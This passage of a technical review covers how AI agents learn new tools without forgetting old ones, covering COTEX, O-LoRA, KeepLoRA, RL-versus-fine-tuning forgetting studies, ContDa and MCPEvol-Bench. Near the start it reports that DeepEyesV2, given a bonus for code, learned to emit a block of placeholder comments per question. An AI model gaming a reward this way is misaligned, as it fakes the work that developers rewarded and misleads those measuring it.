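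The agent is DeepEyesV2, which Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built from the open-weight model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They first tried reinforcement learning alone, but the model soon stopped writing code. When they added a bonus for code, it learned to write one block of placeholder comments per question. They therefore used supervised fine-tuning on runs by larger models before reinforcement learning. Repeating both stages for every new tool would be expensive, so a developer might prefer to add a small adapter.

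### Calling a tool and choosing a tool

COTEX treats whether to call a tool and which tool to call as separate decisions. An agent calls a tool when it judges that it does not yet have enough evidence to answer, and this judgement is much the same whether it then crops an image or searches the web. Which tool it chooses depends on what evidence is missing. If the two decisions depend on different directions in the weights, an agent learning to use a new tool can reuse the directions for calling without disturbing those for choosing.

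A layer of a language model multiplies a list of numbers by a weight matrix to produce another list. A direction here is a pattern of change in that output, such as raising the first number while lowering the tenth. Some directions make a tool call more likely, and some make "crop" more likely than "search".

To find these directions, Seo and colleagues subtract the base model's weights from the agent's. The difference contains all the changes from the agent's training, including those to general reasoning. They then use a singular value decomposition to split the difference into orthogonal directions, which form the columns of a matrix $U$.

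They then take recorded runs of the original agent and measure how badly the model predicts the words that start a tool call. The gradient $G_i$ of this loss shows how a small change to each weight would affect it in run $i$. Over $N$ runs, they calculate:

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(U^\top G_i\right)\left(U^\top G_i\right)^\top$$

The leading eigenvectors of $C$ give the directions in which small changes most affect the decision to call a tool. A second calculation, using only the words that name the tool, finds which of these directions most affect the choice of tool, and COTEX protects those directions.

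As written, the formula keeps every direction from the decomposition. For a square weight matrix, these directions span the whole space, so subtracting the base weights would make no difference unless the smaller directions are dropped.

In DeepEyesV2, 64 directions, less than 2% of the total, captured 88% of the energy (sum of squares) of the gradient for calling a tool. This is good evidence that calling a tool depends on relatively few directions, but it does not show that choosing a tool depends on different ones. COTEX picks its protected directions from among the calling directions, so the two decisions must overlap to some extent.

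### Keeping a new adapter away from old choices

The following matrix defines what a new adapter may change:

$$P = U_{\text{call}}U_{\text{call}}^\top - U_{\text{prot}}U_{\text{prot}}^\top$$

The columns of $U_{\text{call}}$ are the calling directions, and the columns of $U_{\text{prot}}$ are the protected directions. Multiplying a change by $P$ removes any part of it that lies outside the calling directions or along a protected direction.

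Suppose a layer's output has three numbers. The calling directions cover the first two, and the choice between cropping and searching depends on the direction $u = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. Unrestricted training on the depth tool would shift the output by $(2, 1, 3)$. Removing the part unrelated to tool calls leaves $(2, 1, 0)$. The part along $u$ has length $2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2$, so $P$ also subtracts $2u$, or $(1.2, 1.6, 0)$. The remaining shift, $(0.8, -0.6, 0)$, is at right angles to $u$.

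COTEX builds this restriction into the adapter:

$$\Delta W = sRBA$$

Here $s$ is a scaling factor, and the columns of $R$ are the allowed directions. Training changes $A$ and $B$ but not $R$. In the example, $R$ has a single column, $(0.8, -0.6, 0)$, so the adapter can only move the output along one line. After the agent learns a tool, COTEX also protects the directions that most affect the choice of that tool, which leaves fewer allowed directions for the next one.

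A larger adapter is not necessarily safer. *OrthoSkillVLA* (2026), which applies a related method to robot skills, reports that raising the adapter's rank from 64 to 96 lowered the final success rate from 83.5% to 74.1%.

The protection is exact only within each layer. The allowed shift of $(0.8, -0.6, 0)$ passes to the next layer, which could turn it into a different choice of tool. The gradients also describe only small changes from the weights at which the researchers measured them. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the agent keeps its old skills.

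### Turning annotations into tool-use examples

A new specialist usually comes with no examples of an agent using it. For DeepEyesV2's original tools, Hong and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 produce example runs. Seo and colleagues need no teacher model because they use datasets that people have already annotated for the specialist's task.

Suppose an object-detection dataset contains a photograph, the phrase "the cup behind the laptop" and the coordinates of the correct box. The agent receives the photograph, the phrase and an instruction to use the detector. It calls the detector, reads the result and answers. A program compares the answer with the annotated box and keeps the run only if they agree. The same method works for text reading, where the annotation is the correct text, and for depth, where the annotation identifies the nearer point.

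This produced 1,629 runs for text reading, 826 for detection and 911 for depth. Seo and colleagues used about nine tenths of each set for supervised fine-tuning and kept the rest for reinforcement learning.

A correct answer does not prove that the agent used the tool well. On a question with two possible answers, a guess passes the filter half the time, whatever the tool returned. The filter also keeps questions that the agent could have answered without the tool, so some examples may teach unnecessary calls. Toolformer's filter was stricter in this respect, because it kept a call only if the result helped the model predict the text that followed.

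### What the agent gained

The table shows scores before and after the full procedure, including reinforcement learning. For prompting, Seo and colleagues put the tool descriptions and some example runs in the prompt without training the model. For plain fine-tuning, they trained ordinary adapters on the same examples.

| Test | Original agent | Prompting | Plain fine-tuning | COTEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
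| BLINK, nearer of 2 points | 41.1 | 62.1 | 58.1 | 87.1 |
| HardBLINK, nearest of 3 | 30.7 | 38.7 | 43.5 | 95.2 |
| HardBLINK, nearest of 4 | 21.0 | 27.4 | 32.3 | 85.5 |
| HardBLINK, nearest of 5 | 19.4 | 26.6 | 25.0 | 88.7 |
| OCRBench, reading text | 80.4 | 80.1 | 80.9 | 82.5 |
| MultihopSpatial, spatial reasoning | 12.4 | 10.2 | 10.8 | 17.4 |

The BLINK score covers only the benchmark's depth task, which has 124 images. The full benchmark, *BLINK* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2024), has 3,807 questions on 14 visual tasks. Guessing would get half of the depth questions right, so the original agent's 41.1% was below chance. Its HardBLINK scores were also close to chance. The original agent could barely judge depth, so a depth tool had a lot of room to help.

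The HardBLINK scores reflect whether the agent can call the depth tool and read its result, more than whether the result is right. Bigverdi, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Tokens Enhance Visual Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, created the questions by adding markers to BLINK images. They placed the markers using depth maps from Depth Anything, the same specialist that COTEX gave the agent. If Depth Anything misjudges an image, the answer key may contain the same mistake.

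However, reading a depth map takes skill. When Bigverdi and colleagues also gave GPT-4 Turbo the depth maps, its score rose from 58.1% to 70.2% on images with two points but fell from 32.2% to 26.6% on those with five. A program that read the depths from compressed copies of such maps was right 96.7% of the time on the two-point images. Most of the COTEX agent's remaining errors on BLINK probably came from how it used the tool, not from the tool itself.

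The gain on OCRBench is less certain. Hong and colleagues reported 882 out of 1,000 (88.2%) for the original agent, whereas Seo and colleagues measured 80.4%. The two teams presumably ran the test differently, and the 7.8-point gap between their results is much larger than the 2.1 points that COTEX added.

### What the 0.3-point drop covers

Seo and colleagues report that performance with existing tools dropped by at most 0.3 points. That drop was on HRBench 4K, a test of small details in large images, where the agent's score fell from 76.6 to 76.3. Its score rose from 71.3 to 71.4 on the 8K version and from 81.7 to 83.3 on VStar, another test that depends on cropping. Cropping remained the agent's most frequent tool call on VStar and HRBench 8K.

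The score on SEED-Bench-2-Plus, a test of images containing text, fell slightly more, from 69.8 to 69.4. Seo and colleagues use it to assess text reading, but Hong and colleagues found that the original agent cropped images, marked regions and did calculations on this test too. The drop is only 0.4 points, but it shows that the headline result depends on which tests are counted as tests of the old tools.

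Reinforcement learning also affects the figure. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the agent scored 80.6 on VStar, 1.1 points below where it started, and reinforcement learning then raised the score by 2.7 points. The final result therefore combines any loss from adding tools with a gain from further training. To separate the two effects, one could give the original agent similar reinforcement learning without new tools.

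The plain fine-tuning baseline did not get this extra training, so its VStar score of 75.9 in the main comparison is its score after supervised fine-tuning. At that same stage, COTEX led by 4.7 points, or nine of VStar's 191 questions. Its 7.4-point lead in the main comparison is larger because it compares COTEX with the extra training to the baseline without it.

Scores also rose with COTEX for a second agent, Metis, from 90.6 to 92.5 on VStar and from 79.0 to 80.6 on HRBench 4K. Metis comes from *Act Wisely* (2026), which trains agents to avoid needless tool calls. An agent can evidently gain new tools without losing old skills, although these results do not show how much the protected directions contributed.

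### O-LoRA and KeepLoRA

Two older methods also restrict the directions in which adapters can change a model. O-LoRA, from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, freezes each finished adapter and adds a penalty when it trains the next one:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\sum_{i<t}\lVert A_i^\top A_t\rVert^2$$

The columns of $A_t$ are the new adapter's directions, the columns of $A_i$ are an earlier adapter's directions, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the new directions are at right angles to all the earlier ones. After a model had learned four text-classification tasks in sequence, its average accuracy was 75.8% with O-LoRA and 66.4% with separate adapters but no penalty. Training on all four tasks at once gave 80.0%.

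KeepLoRA, from Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *KeepLoRA*, starts from the gradient $G$ for the new task and removes two kinds of direction:

$$\hat{G} = G - W_pW_p^\top G - MM^\top G$$

$W_p$ contains the strongest directions in the pretrained weights, which Luo and colleagues found to hold mostly general knowledge. $M$ contains the main directions in the inputs from earlier tasks. KeepLoRA builds the new adapter from the directions left after removing both, so the adapter should have little effect when an input resembles those from an earlier task. A COTEX adapter can respond to such an input, but it can't change the layer's output along a protected direction.

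On 11 image-classification tasks, KeepLoRA's final average accuracy was 86.1%, compared with 78.3% for O-LoRA. Nearly all the benefit of its protection came from removing the $M$ directions. Accuracy was 75.4% with neither kind of direction removed, 76.5% with only $W_p$ removed, and the full 86.1% with only $M$ removed.

Seo and colleagues compared these methods with COTEX after supervised fine-tuning on all three tools. The last column below adds up the correct answers that the percentages imply:

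| Method | VStar | Text reading | Detection | Depth | New-tool questions right, of 330 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 75.9% | 44.0% | 47.1% | 64.9% | 164 |
| O-LoRA | 78.0% | 42.2% | 51.7% | 64.9% | 165 |
| KeepLoRA | 74.3% | 43.4% | 56.3% | 87.0% | 188 |
| COTEX | 80.6% | 42.2% | 35.6% | 93.5% | 173 |

COTEX kept the highest VStar score, but KeepLoRA answered the most new-tool questions correctly. The best choice depends on whether a developer cares more about the agent's original skills or its new ones.

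The comparison favours COTEX on the original skills. Those skills are in the agent's main weights, so O-LoRA had no earlier adapter to compare its first new one with. After the text reader was added, O-LoRA's scores were identical to those of plain fine-tuning. The published form of KeepLoRA also starts with an empty store of earlier inputs, so it has only the much weaker protection from $W_p$. COTEX, by contrast, used recorded runs of the original agent to find what to protect. A developer could have mixed those runs into the training data as replay, but the comparison has no replay baseline.

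The depth scores suggest that part of COTEX's success may also come from starting its adapter with useful directions. COTEX and KeepLoRA, which both use gradients to choose where an adapter can make changes, scored 93.5% and 87.0%. Plain fine-tuning and O-LoRA, which don't, both scored 64.9%. Training on depth lasted only about 100 steps, with a learning rate one thousandth of that in O-LoRA's original experiments. Starting with useful directions is a clear advantage under those conditions. Plain fine-tuning might have caught up at a higher learning rate, though perhaps with more forgetting.

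Small steps may also explain why plain fine-tuning did so little damage here. But in the experiment with 50 web services, one more round of training without replay wiped out nearly all of the model's skill with the first batch. It may also have helped that Seo and colleagues did not change the model's output layer, which turns its internal state into words. In *A Deafening Silence* (2026), which tested adapters for learning Korean, letting the output layer change increased forgetting about 23-fold.

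### Detection got worse when the agent learned depth

COTEX's main weakness was that the agent became less accurate with tools it had just added. Detection accuracy fell from 50.6% after the agent learned to use the detector to 35.6% after it learned to use the depth estimator. Text reading fell from 46.4% to 42.2% over the same two additions. Average forgetting for these two tools was 9.6 points with COTEX and 1.7 with plain fine-tuning. It was zero with O-LoRA and KeepLoRA, whose final scores on both tools were the highest they reached.

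These scores come from small sets of questions, with 166 for text reading, 87 for detection and 77 for depth. The agent answered 13 fewer detection questions correctly, which is probably too many to be chance alone, but the comparison covers only one order of tools. Depth training might have harmed detection less if the agent had learned the tools in another order.

The questions are also unusual because they come from the filtered runs that Seo and colleagues set aside for reinforcement learning. The agent had already answered each one correctly at least once when told to use the tool. After supervised fine-tuning on all three tools, it got most of the text-reading and detection questions wrong.

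One reason is that the agent often did not call the tools. It used the text reader on 28.9% of the text questions and the detector on 32.2% of the detection questions. COTEX protects the directions for choosing a tool but leaves other calling directions open to change. Training on depth may therefore have changed when the agent calls a tool for a detection question. The detector's call rate before depth training would help test this, but the main results give only the later rate.

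Reinforcement learning restored many of the missing detector calls. The agent used the detector on 72 of the 87 questions, up from 28, and detection accuracy rose from 35.6% to 47.1%. That is close to the 50.6% it had reached before learning depth, but the agent had now trained on these questions, so the higher score doesn't show that it would do as well on new ones.

Depth accuracy fell from 93.5% to 74.0% at the same stage, even though the agent was also training on those 77 questions. It still called the depth estimator every time, so it must have become worse at writing the inputs or using the results. Across all three tools, it answered 171 of the 330 questions correctly after reinforcement learning, down from 173. Reinforcement learning may cause less forgetting than imitation, as the next section discusses, but here it mostly improved accuracy with one new tool while reducing it with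 another.

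## Does reinforcement learning forget less than supervised fine-tuning?

Without replay, supervised fine-tuning on new web services erased most of a model's skill with the old ones. Most direct comparisons have found that reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts, damages earlier abilities less. One of them, *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), included a test with tool use as the new skill.

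### The tool-use test

Shenfeld and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5 3B on ToolAlpaca, a set of simulated tool-use cases. They trained some with supervised fine-tuning and others with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program compared the tool calls in each model's output with the correct calls. The researchers measured forgetting with six general benchmarks covering common sense, factual accuracy, general knowledge, following instructions and programming.

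Either method forgets less if it trains more gently, so comparing one run of each would not be fair. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained many models with different settings and plotted each model's accuracy on the old benchmarks against its accuracy on the new task. For each method, they kept the models within two points of the best trade-offs and fitted a curve to them. The method with the higher curve forgets less at the same accuracy on the new task. The settings they list allow 80 combinations for supervised fine-tuning and only 10 for reinforcement learning, so supervised fine-tuning had more chances to produce a good trade-off.

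The tool-use result appears as a graph rather than a table of numbers. With reinforcement learning, scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed as tool-use accuracy rose. With supervised fine-tuning, the model kept some of its old abilities while tool-use accuracy was fairly low, then lost them quickly as accuracy approached its highest level. A developer who needs only a modest improvement in tool use may therefore lose little by using supervised fine-tuning.

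The test did not measure whether the model could still use tools it had learned earlier. A model could keep its scores on all six benchmarks and still forget how to call a weather service, for example.

### Two ways to solve the same task

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model's behaviour on the new task. They measure this distance by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model gives response $y$ with probability $\pi_0(y)$ and the trained model gives it with probability $\pi(y)$, then:

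$$\text{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

The result is zero if the two models behave identically, and large if the trained model has almost stopped doing something the original often did.

Suppose tools A and B can both answer a new type of request, but the model sometimes writes a call that fails. The table shows two trained models that each succeed 98% of the time.

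| Model | Calls A | Calls B | Call fails | KL from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Small shift | 73.5% | 24.5% | 2% | 0.30 |
| Large shift | 1% | 97% | 2% | 2.60 |

Reinforcement learning tends to produce the small shift. The model already calls A three times as often as B, so it earns rewards with A three times as often, and in the ideal case both calls become more likely in the same proportion. With supervised fine-tuning, the shift depends on the examples. If they all used B, the result could be the large shift. If they all used A, and the model ended up calling A 97% of the time and B 1%, the KL divergence would be only 0.77.

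### How well distance predicts forgetting

To test this idea with many training runs, Shenfeld and colleagues used a small network that could label handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They trained it further on the digits alone, accepting any even label for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one. KL divergence on the digits explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, compared with 58% for the best measure of change in the weights. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

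In a further test, supervised fine-tuning on correct digit labels chosen to keep the KL divergence as small as possible caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is good evidence that forgetting depends more on what the model learns to do than on the training method.

GRPO differs from imitation by training on the model's own attempts and by learning from failures. Its advantage seems to come from the first difference. On science questions, a version that learned only from the model's successes had a similar trade-off to GRPO. A method that learned from other models' right and wrong answers behaved more like supervised fine-tuning.

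Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion with other models and tasks. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU questions, supervised fine-tuning raised its MMLU score by 11.1 points but lowered its average on other tests by 38.5 points. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, raised the MMLU score by 14.6 points with no loss on the other tests. On instruction following, supervised fine-tuning gained more than GRPO (25.2 points against 18.4) but lost far more on the other tests (27.8 against 3.4).

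Reinforcement learning may not be necessary to get most of this benefit. Chen and colleagues also had Qwen models generate new answers at the start of each pass through the data, then fine-tuned the models on the correct answers. This matched or beat ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the new task, with little or no forgetting. Using only answers generated before training began did not work nearly as well.

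KL divergence predicted forgetting less well in their experiments, with a correlation of 0.52. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), the correlation was moderately positive on one dataset and often negative on another, though each figure came from only six training runs. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues found that a model trained with reinforcement learning retained more than a fine-tuned one despite a larger KL divergence. However, they measured the divergence on old tasks rather than the new one and started reinforcement learning from the fine-tuned model, so their experiment did not directly test the original claim.

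The source of the examples also matters. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen model and a Gemma model both learned from examples written by a larger Qwen model. The Gemma model forgot much more broadly. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the Qwen model even outscored the models trained with reinforcement learning. The examples were probably closer to what the Qwen model would have written itself.

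### Penalising distance during fine-tuning

If distance causes forgetting, supervised fine-tuning could include a penalty for it. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, researchers at IBM and Mila did this by adding a KL term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{imitation}} + \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its original behaviour on the new examples. The researchers trained adapters for four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples of each of five writing tasks. They measured forgetting on the same six benchmarks that Shenfeld and colleagues used. In some runs, they also mixed in one passage of public web text for each new example, as a substitute for the models' original training data.

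| KL penalty ($\beta$) | Web text | Points lost on old benchmarks | Points gained on new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.001 | No | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | No | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | No | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| None | Yes | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.001 | Yes | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 0.01 | Yes | −0.1 | 1.5 |

The figures are averages over the four models. The weakest penalty nearly halved forgetting without reducing what the models learned. Stronger penalties nearly eliminated forgetting, but the models learned less. Adding web text cut forgetting to less than a fifth of its original level. Without either remedy, the largest model lost 20.9 points and ended up slightly below the smallest model's starting score.

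None of the five tasks involved tools, and the experiment did not include reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute part of reinforcement learning's advantage to the KL penalties that developers often add to it, but Shenfeld and colleagues used no KL penalty. Chen and colleagues found that removing theirs made little difference, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions.

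### Showing an agent examples only when it fails

Reinforcement learning has a weakness when a tool is new, because GRPO learns nothing from a task if every attempt fails. *TSRL* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding a step of imitating an expert's example when all eight of the agent's attempts at a task fail. If at least one attempt succeeds, the agent learns by reinforcement alone. The weight on imitation falls steadily to zero, so the agent can eventually depart from the expert's approach.

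Fu and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They used GRPO to train an agent first on one and then on the other. The table shows success rates after the second round of training.

| Second round of training | ALFWorld (old) | WebShop (new) | WebShop (old) | ALFWorld (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 2.8% | 64.3% | 24.2% |
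| Supervised fine-tuning | 69.3% | 18.3% | 29.4% | 64.2% |
| GRPO | 74.2% | 70.0% | 65.0% | 78.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 70.3% | 60.2% | 58.7% | 84.3% |
| TSRL | 75.5% | 74.5% | 68.3% | 85.2% |

This test is more relevant to agents than general benchmarks are, because it measures whether an agent keeps a skill it learned in an earlier round. Supervised fine-tuning cut success on WebShop by more than half, while GRPO preserved it.

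Fu and colleagues report that TSRL retained up to 9.6 points more than fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Compared with GRPO alone, TSRL scored only 1.3 points higher on the old task with the tasks in one order and 3.3 points higher with the order reversed. Its advantage was clearer in learning new tasks, as it scored 7.2 points higher than GRPO when ALFWorld was the new task. When ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, came after the other two tasks, TSRL retained slightly less than GRPO on both old tasks (71.5% against 71.7%, and 68.3% against 68.9%) but did better on ScienceWorld (31.9 against 29.3).

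### Reinforcement learning can also forget

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found much larger losses. The team, which includes several KeepLoRA researchers, taught Qwen3-VL-4B five visual tasks in sequence: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. They chose recent datasets because a model may have seen older ones in its original training, which could make those skills easier to keep.

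With GRPO, average accuracy across the five tasks fell from 59.3% just after the model learned each one to 48.5% at the end of training. With supervised fine-tuning, it fell from 62.8% to 40.3%. On the first four tasks, which the model had time to forget, the average loss was 13.6 points with GRPO and 28.1 with supervised fine-tuning. The model forgot about half as much with GRPO, but it still forgot a lot. Its final navigation score was 15.3%, below the 20.8% it had scored before any training. GRPO also lowered the model's average on a set of general benchmarks from 59.5 to 53.1, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 44.9.

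Luo and colleagues argue that KL divergence on the new task is the wrong quantity to control, because it measures how much the model's answers to new questions have changed, and forgetting is a change in its answers to old ones. The two changes should be correlated only if the tasks are similar. For example, an agent learning to use a depth estimator could stay close to its original behaviour on depth questions and still change how it handles requests to read text.

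Their remedy does not need old examples. It penalises further changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks, on the assumption that these weights are the important ones for those tasks. Adding it to GSPO, a variant of GRPO, raised final accuracy from 55.9% to 67.3%. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave only 56.2%.

In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning preserved old behaviour when the new behaviour was fairly close to something the simulated model already did, but the model began to forget as the distance grew. Training a model to use a tool with an unfamiliar format might cause similar forgetting.

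### When the reward discourages tool calls

Reinforcement learning can also remove tool use that supervised fine-tuning has just taught. In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to teach three copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to zoom into images and run code. Each tool-using example contained one call for the first copy, two or three for the second, and at least four for the third. All three copies then went through the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct final answers.

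| Calls per example | Used a tool, before | Used a tool, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.7% | 75.0% | 59.3% | 67.7% |
| 2 or 3 | 58.5% | 20.8% | 47.4% | 67.7% |
| 4 or more | 50.6% | 5.4% | 43.5% | 66.2% |

The copy trained on the longest examples almost stopped using tools, although its accuracy rose by nearly 23 points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would not have noticed. Hu and colleagues explain the change with an idealised model of training:

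$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I(1-I)(C-D)$$

Here $I$ is the share of attempts that use a tool, $C$ is the success rate of those attempts, and $D$ is the success rate of attempts without a tool. Tool use grows only if $C$ is higher than $D$. Before reinforcement learning, the third copy was right 43.5% of the time with tools available and 63.5% with them switched off, so it could improve by abandoning them. The model may still be able to call a tool it has stopped using, but it gets no benefit from that tool on questions that need it.

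The longest examples also had the least reasoning before each call, averaging 161 tokens compared with 623 in the one-call examples. Hu and colleagues repeated the training using only the long examples with the most reasoning before each call, about a quarter of the original material. Accuracy after reinforcement learning improved on all five tests, although the model did not consistently call tools more often.

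## Updating tool descriptions instead of weights: ContDa and MCPEvol-Bench

A developer can also leave an agent's weights fixed and update only its tool descriptions. The agent can still fail at a task it used to solve, because it now reads a different description or calls a tool that works differently.

Tools change often. For *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked 1,869 remote tool servers every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. They also traced the version histories of 515 downloadable servers and found that, by the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%.

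### How ContDa rewrites descriptions

In *Beyond Static Toolsets*, Wu, Meij and Yilmaz (2026) describe a "stability–adaptation dilemma" in which an agent has to keep its old competence while it learns what new tools can do. Their method, ContDa (continual documentation adaptation), changes only the tool documentation.

ContDa explores a new tool by comparing it with related tools the agent already has. Suppose an agent with one weather tool gets a second. ContDa might test the new tool on a forecast that the old one can give, then on hourly figures that the old one lacks. If the new tool gave better hourly forecasts but failed for small towns, its description could include instructions to prefer it for hourly forecasts and use the old tool for small towns.

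According to its code page, *ContDa* has a language model make up plausible user requests for a new tool, call the tool, and rewrite its description based on the results. In later rounds, it also retrieves similar older tools. It then groups similar tools and adds short notes on how they differ. The example on the page uses GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, for five rounds of new tools.

Ordinary documentation rarely contains such notes. *DocsChisel* (2026), which presents a framework for improving tool documentation, analyzed 14 tool datasets and found that all of them describe what each tool does, but only two include recommendations on when to use a tool.

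Calling a tool to learn about it is harmless for something like a weather service, but a trial call to a payment service may move money. When no real response is available, the ContDa code can use a substitute server, which has a language model imitate the tool. A description based on this imitation could be wrong about the real tool.

*OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) tests agents whose tools are poorly documented. The paper's method, ToolObserver, also calls the tools and refines their descriptions. Samaya AI, the company behind part of this work, reports that ToolObserver did 18.6% better on average than earlier methods and used 3.5 to 7.5 times fewer tokens.

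### Measuring old and new tasks separately

An agent's average score can rise even if it can no longer do some tasks it used to solve. Suppose it solves 60 of 100 tasks before an update and 70 afterwards. It may have gained 10 tasks and lost none, or gained 25 and lost 15. The difference matters to a company that relies on those 15 tasks.

Wu and colleagues therefore measure stability and adaptation separately from average performance. They tested three patterns of change on extended versions of StableToolBench and RestBench, which both test an agent's ability to call web services. They report that ContDa consistently improved average performance, mainly by identifying what new tools could do, with limited loss of the ability to solve earlier tasks.

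ContDa doesn't change the weights, so one likely cause of that loss is that every later task uses the rewritten description, including old tasks that the person or program rewriting it didn't consider. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) raises the same concern about agents that edit their own prompts, memory and skill files.

### Eleven kinds of change and 12 models

For their benchmark, Liu and colleagues collected 123 servers with 1,272 tools and had a language model write 201 tasks for them. Claude Opus 4.5 then modified the servers' code in five rounds, making one of 11 kinds of change to a server each time. Four kinds add, replace, remove or integrate tools, four alter the inputs, and three edit only the descriptions. Claude was told to keep the original functions working, and automatic tests checked the modified tools.

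A DeepSeek model scored each agent from 1 to 10 on how fully it completed the task. The table shows eight of the 12 models.

| Model | Original servers | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.28 | 5.94 | 5.32 | −15.3% |
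| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.73 | 5.20 | 4.96 | −13.4% |
| GPT-4o | 5.24 | 5.03 | 4.43 | −15.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 | +2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.88 | 3.93 | +2.3% |

The first three models did about equally well on the original servers, so a test on fixed tools would not have distinguished them. Judging by the variation over five evaluations, the drops for GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 are far too large to be chance, while the drop for Opus 4.6 is less than two standard errors. Llama's score was so low from the start that it could not fall much, but that doesn't explain why Gemma's score held steady.

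Liu and colleagues also combine performance and stability into one number, the mean of a task's three scores minus their standard deviation. An improvement from 5 to 6 to 7 therefore gives the same result as a decline from 7 to 6 to 5. A developer looking for lost skills would do better to use separate measures, as Wu and colleagues do.

The basic agents in this test had no memory of the original servers and started each task afresh with the current descriptions, so habits formed on those servers cannot explain the drops. Part of the drop may come from how the researchers chose the tasks. A language model wrote them for the original servers, and the researchers kept only those that seemed solvable there.

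A check on real version histories supports this suspicion. On 86 tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 with current versions of the servers and 6.63 with older ones, and Sonnet 4.6 scored 7.33 and 6.47. Liu and colleagues take this as confirmation that real changes lower scores similarly. But these drops came from switching to older versions, which had much the same effect as switching to newer ones. Scores may be highest on the version the tasks were written for, although the older servers may also have lacked some useful tools. Writing a second set of tasks for the modified servers would help separate these explanations.

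### The train tickets

One task asked the agent to plan a business trip from Beijing to Shanghai by checking which high-speed trains had tickets for the following Wednesday morning and adding them to a travel list. The ticket tool accepted either a name or a station code for the departure station. With the original description, the agent called the tool directly, got all the trains between the two cities and received a perfect score.

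The modified tool could also filter tickets by price, which did not matter for this task. The important change was in the description of the departure station, which still allowed a name or a code but now added that another tool could look up the code. The agent first used that other tool to get the codes VNP and SHH, then searched only for trains between those two stations. Its list left out trains that used the cities' other stations, and its score fell to 5.

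The new sentence was true, and the agent's old call would still have worked. No tool returned an error. The agent got a list of trains that looked normal but was incomplete, much like the partial data that led agents to wrong answers in the experiments by Kaynar and colleagues. Restoring the old sentence would probably have fixed the problem, but this is a single published example, and the same agent might choose differently on another run.

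Edits to descriptions were among the most harmful changes overall. Liu and colleagues estimate that updating a tool's description lowered the score by 0.81 points, compared with 0.96 for adding a tool. Removing a tool lowered it by only 0.13, perhaps because Claude first moved the tool's essential functions to another tool. These estimates are rough because they divide the loss on a server with several changes equally among those changes.

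This result matters for ContDa because it also rewrites descriptions. ContDa bases its text on what the tool did, which should make the text more accurate. But the sentence about station codes was also accurate, and it still changed how the agent solved an old task. A developer who rewrites a description should therefore rerun old tasks, including those the new text was not meant to affect.

Extra planning, reflection or memory raised GPT-5.4's score on the final servers from 6.24 to between 6.52 and 6.71. Memory helped most, recovering nearly half of the loss. The published comparison covers only the final servers, so the additions might have raised the score on the original servers just as much. In that case, they would have made the agent better in general but no more adaptable.

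### Keeping notes up to date as the toolset changes

Liu and colleagues gave their agents the right servers from the start. *Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) made agents search a large catalogue of tools that changed over six versions. It has 1,588 tasks in 42 fields, and 397 of the tasks are for testing. Between versions, some tools got new names or inputs, split into several tools or merged into one. The old tool sometimes stayed alongside its replacement and sometimes disappeared, but every original function remained available in some form.

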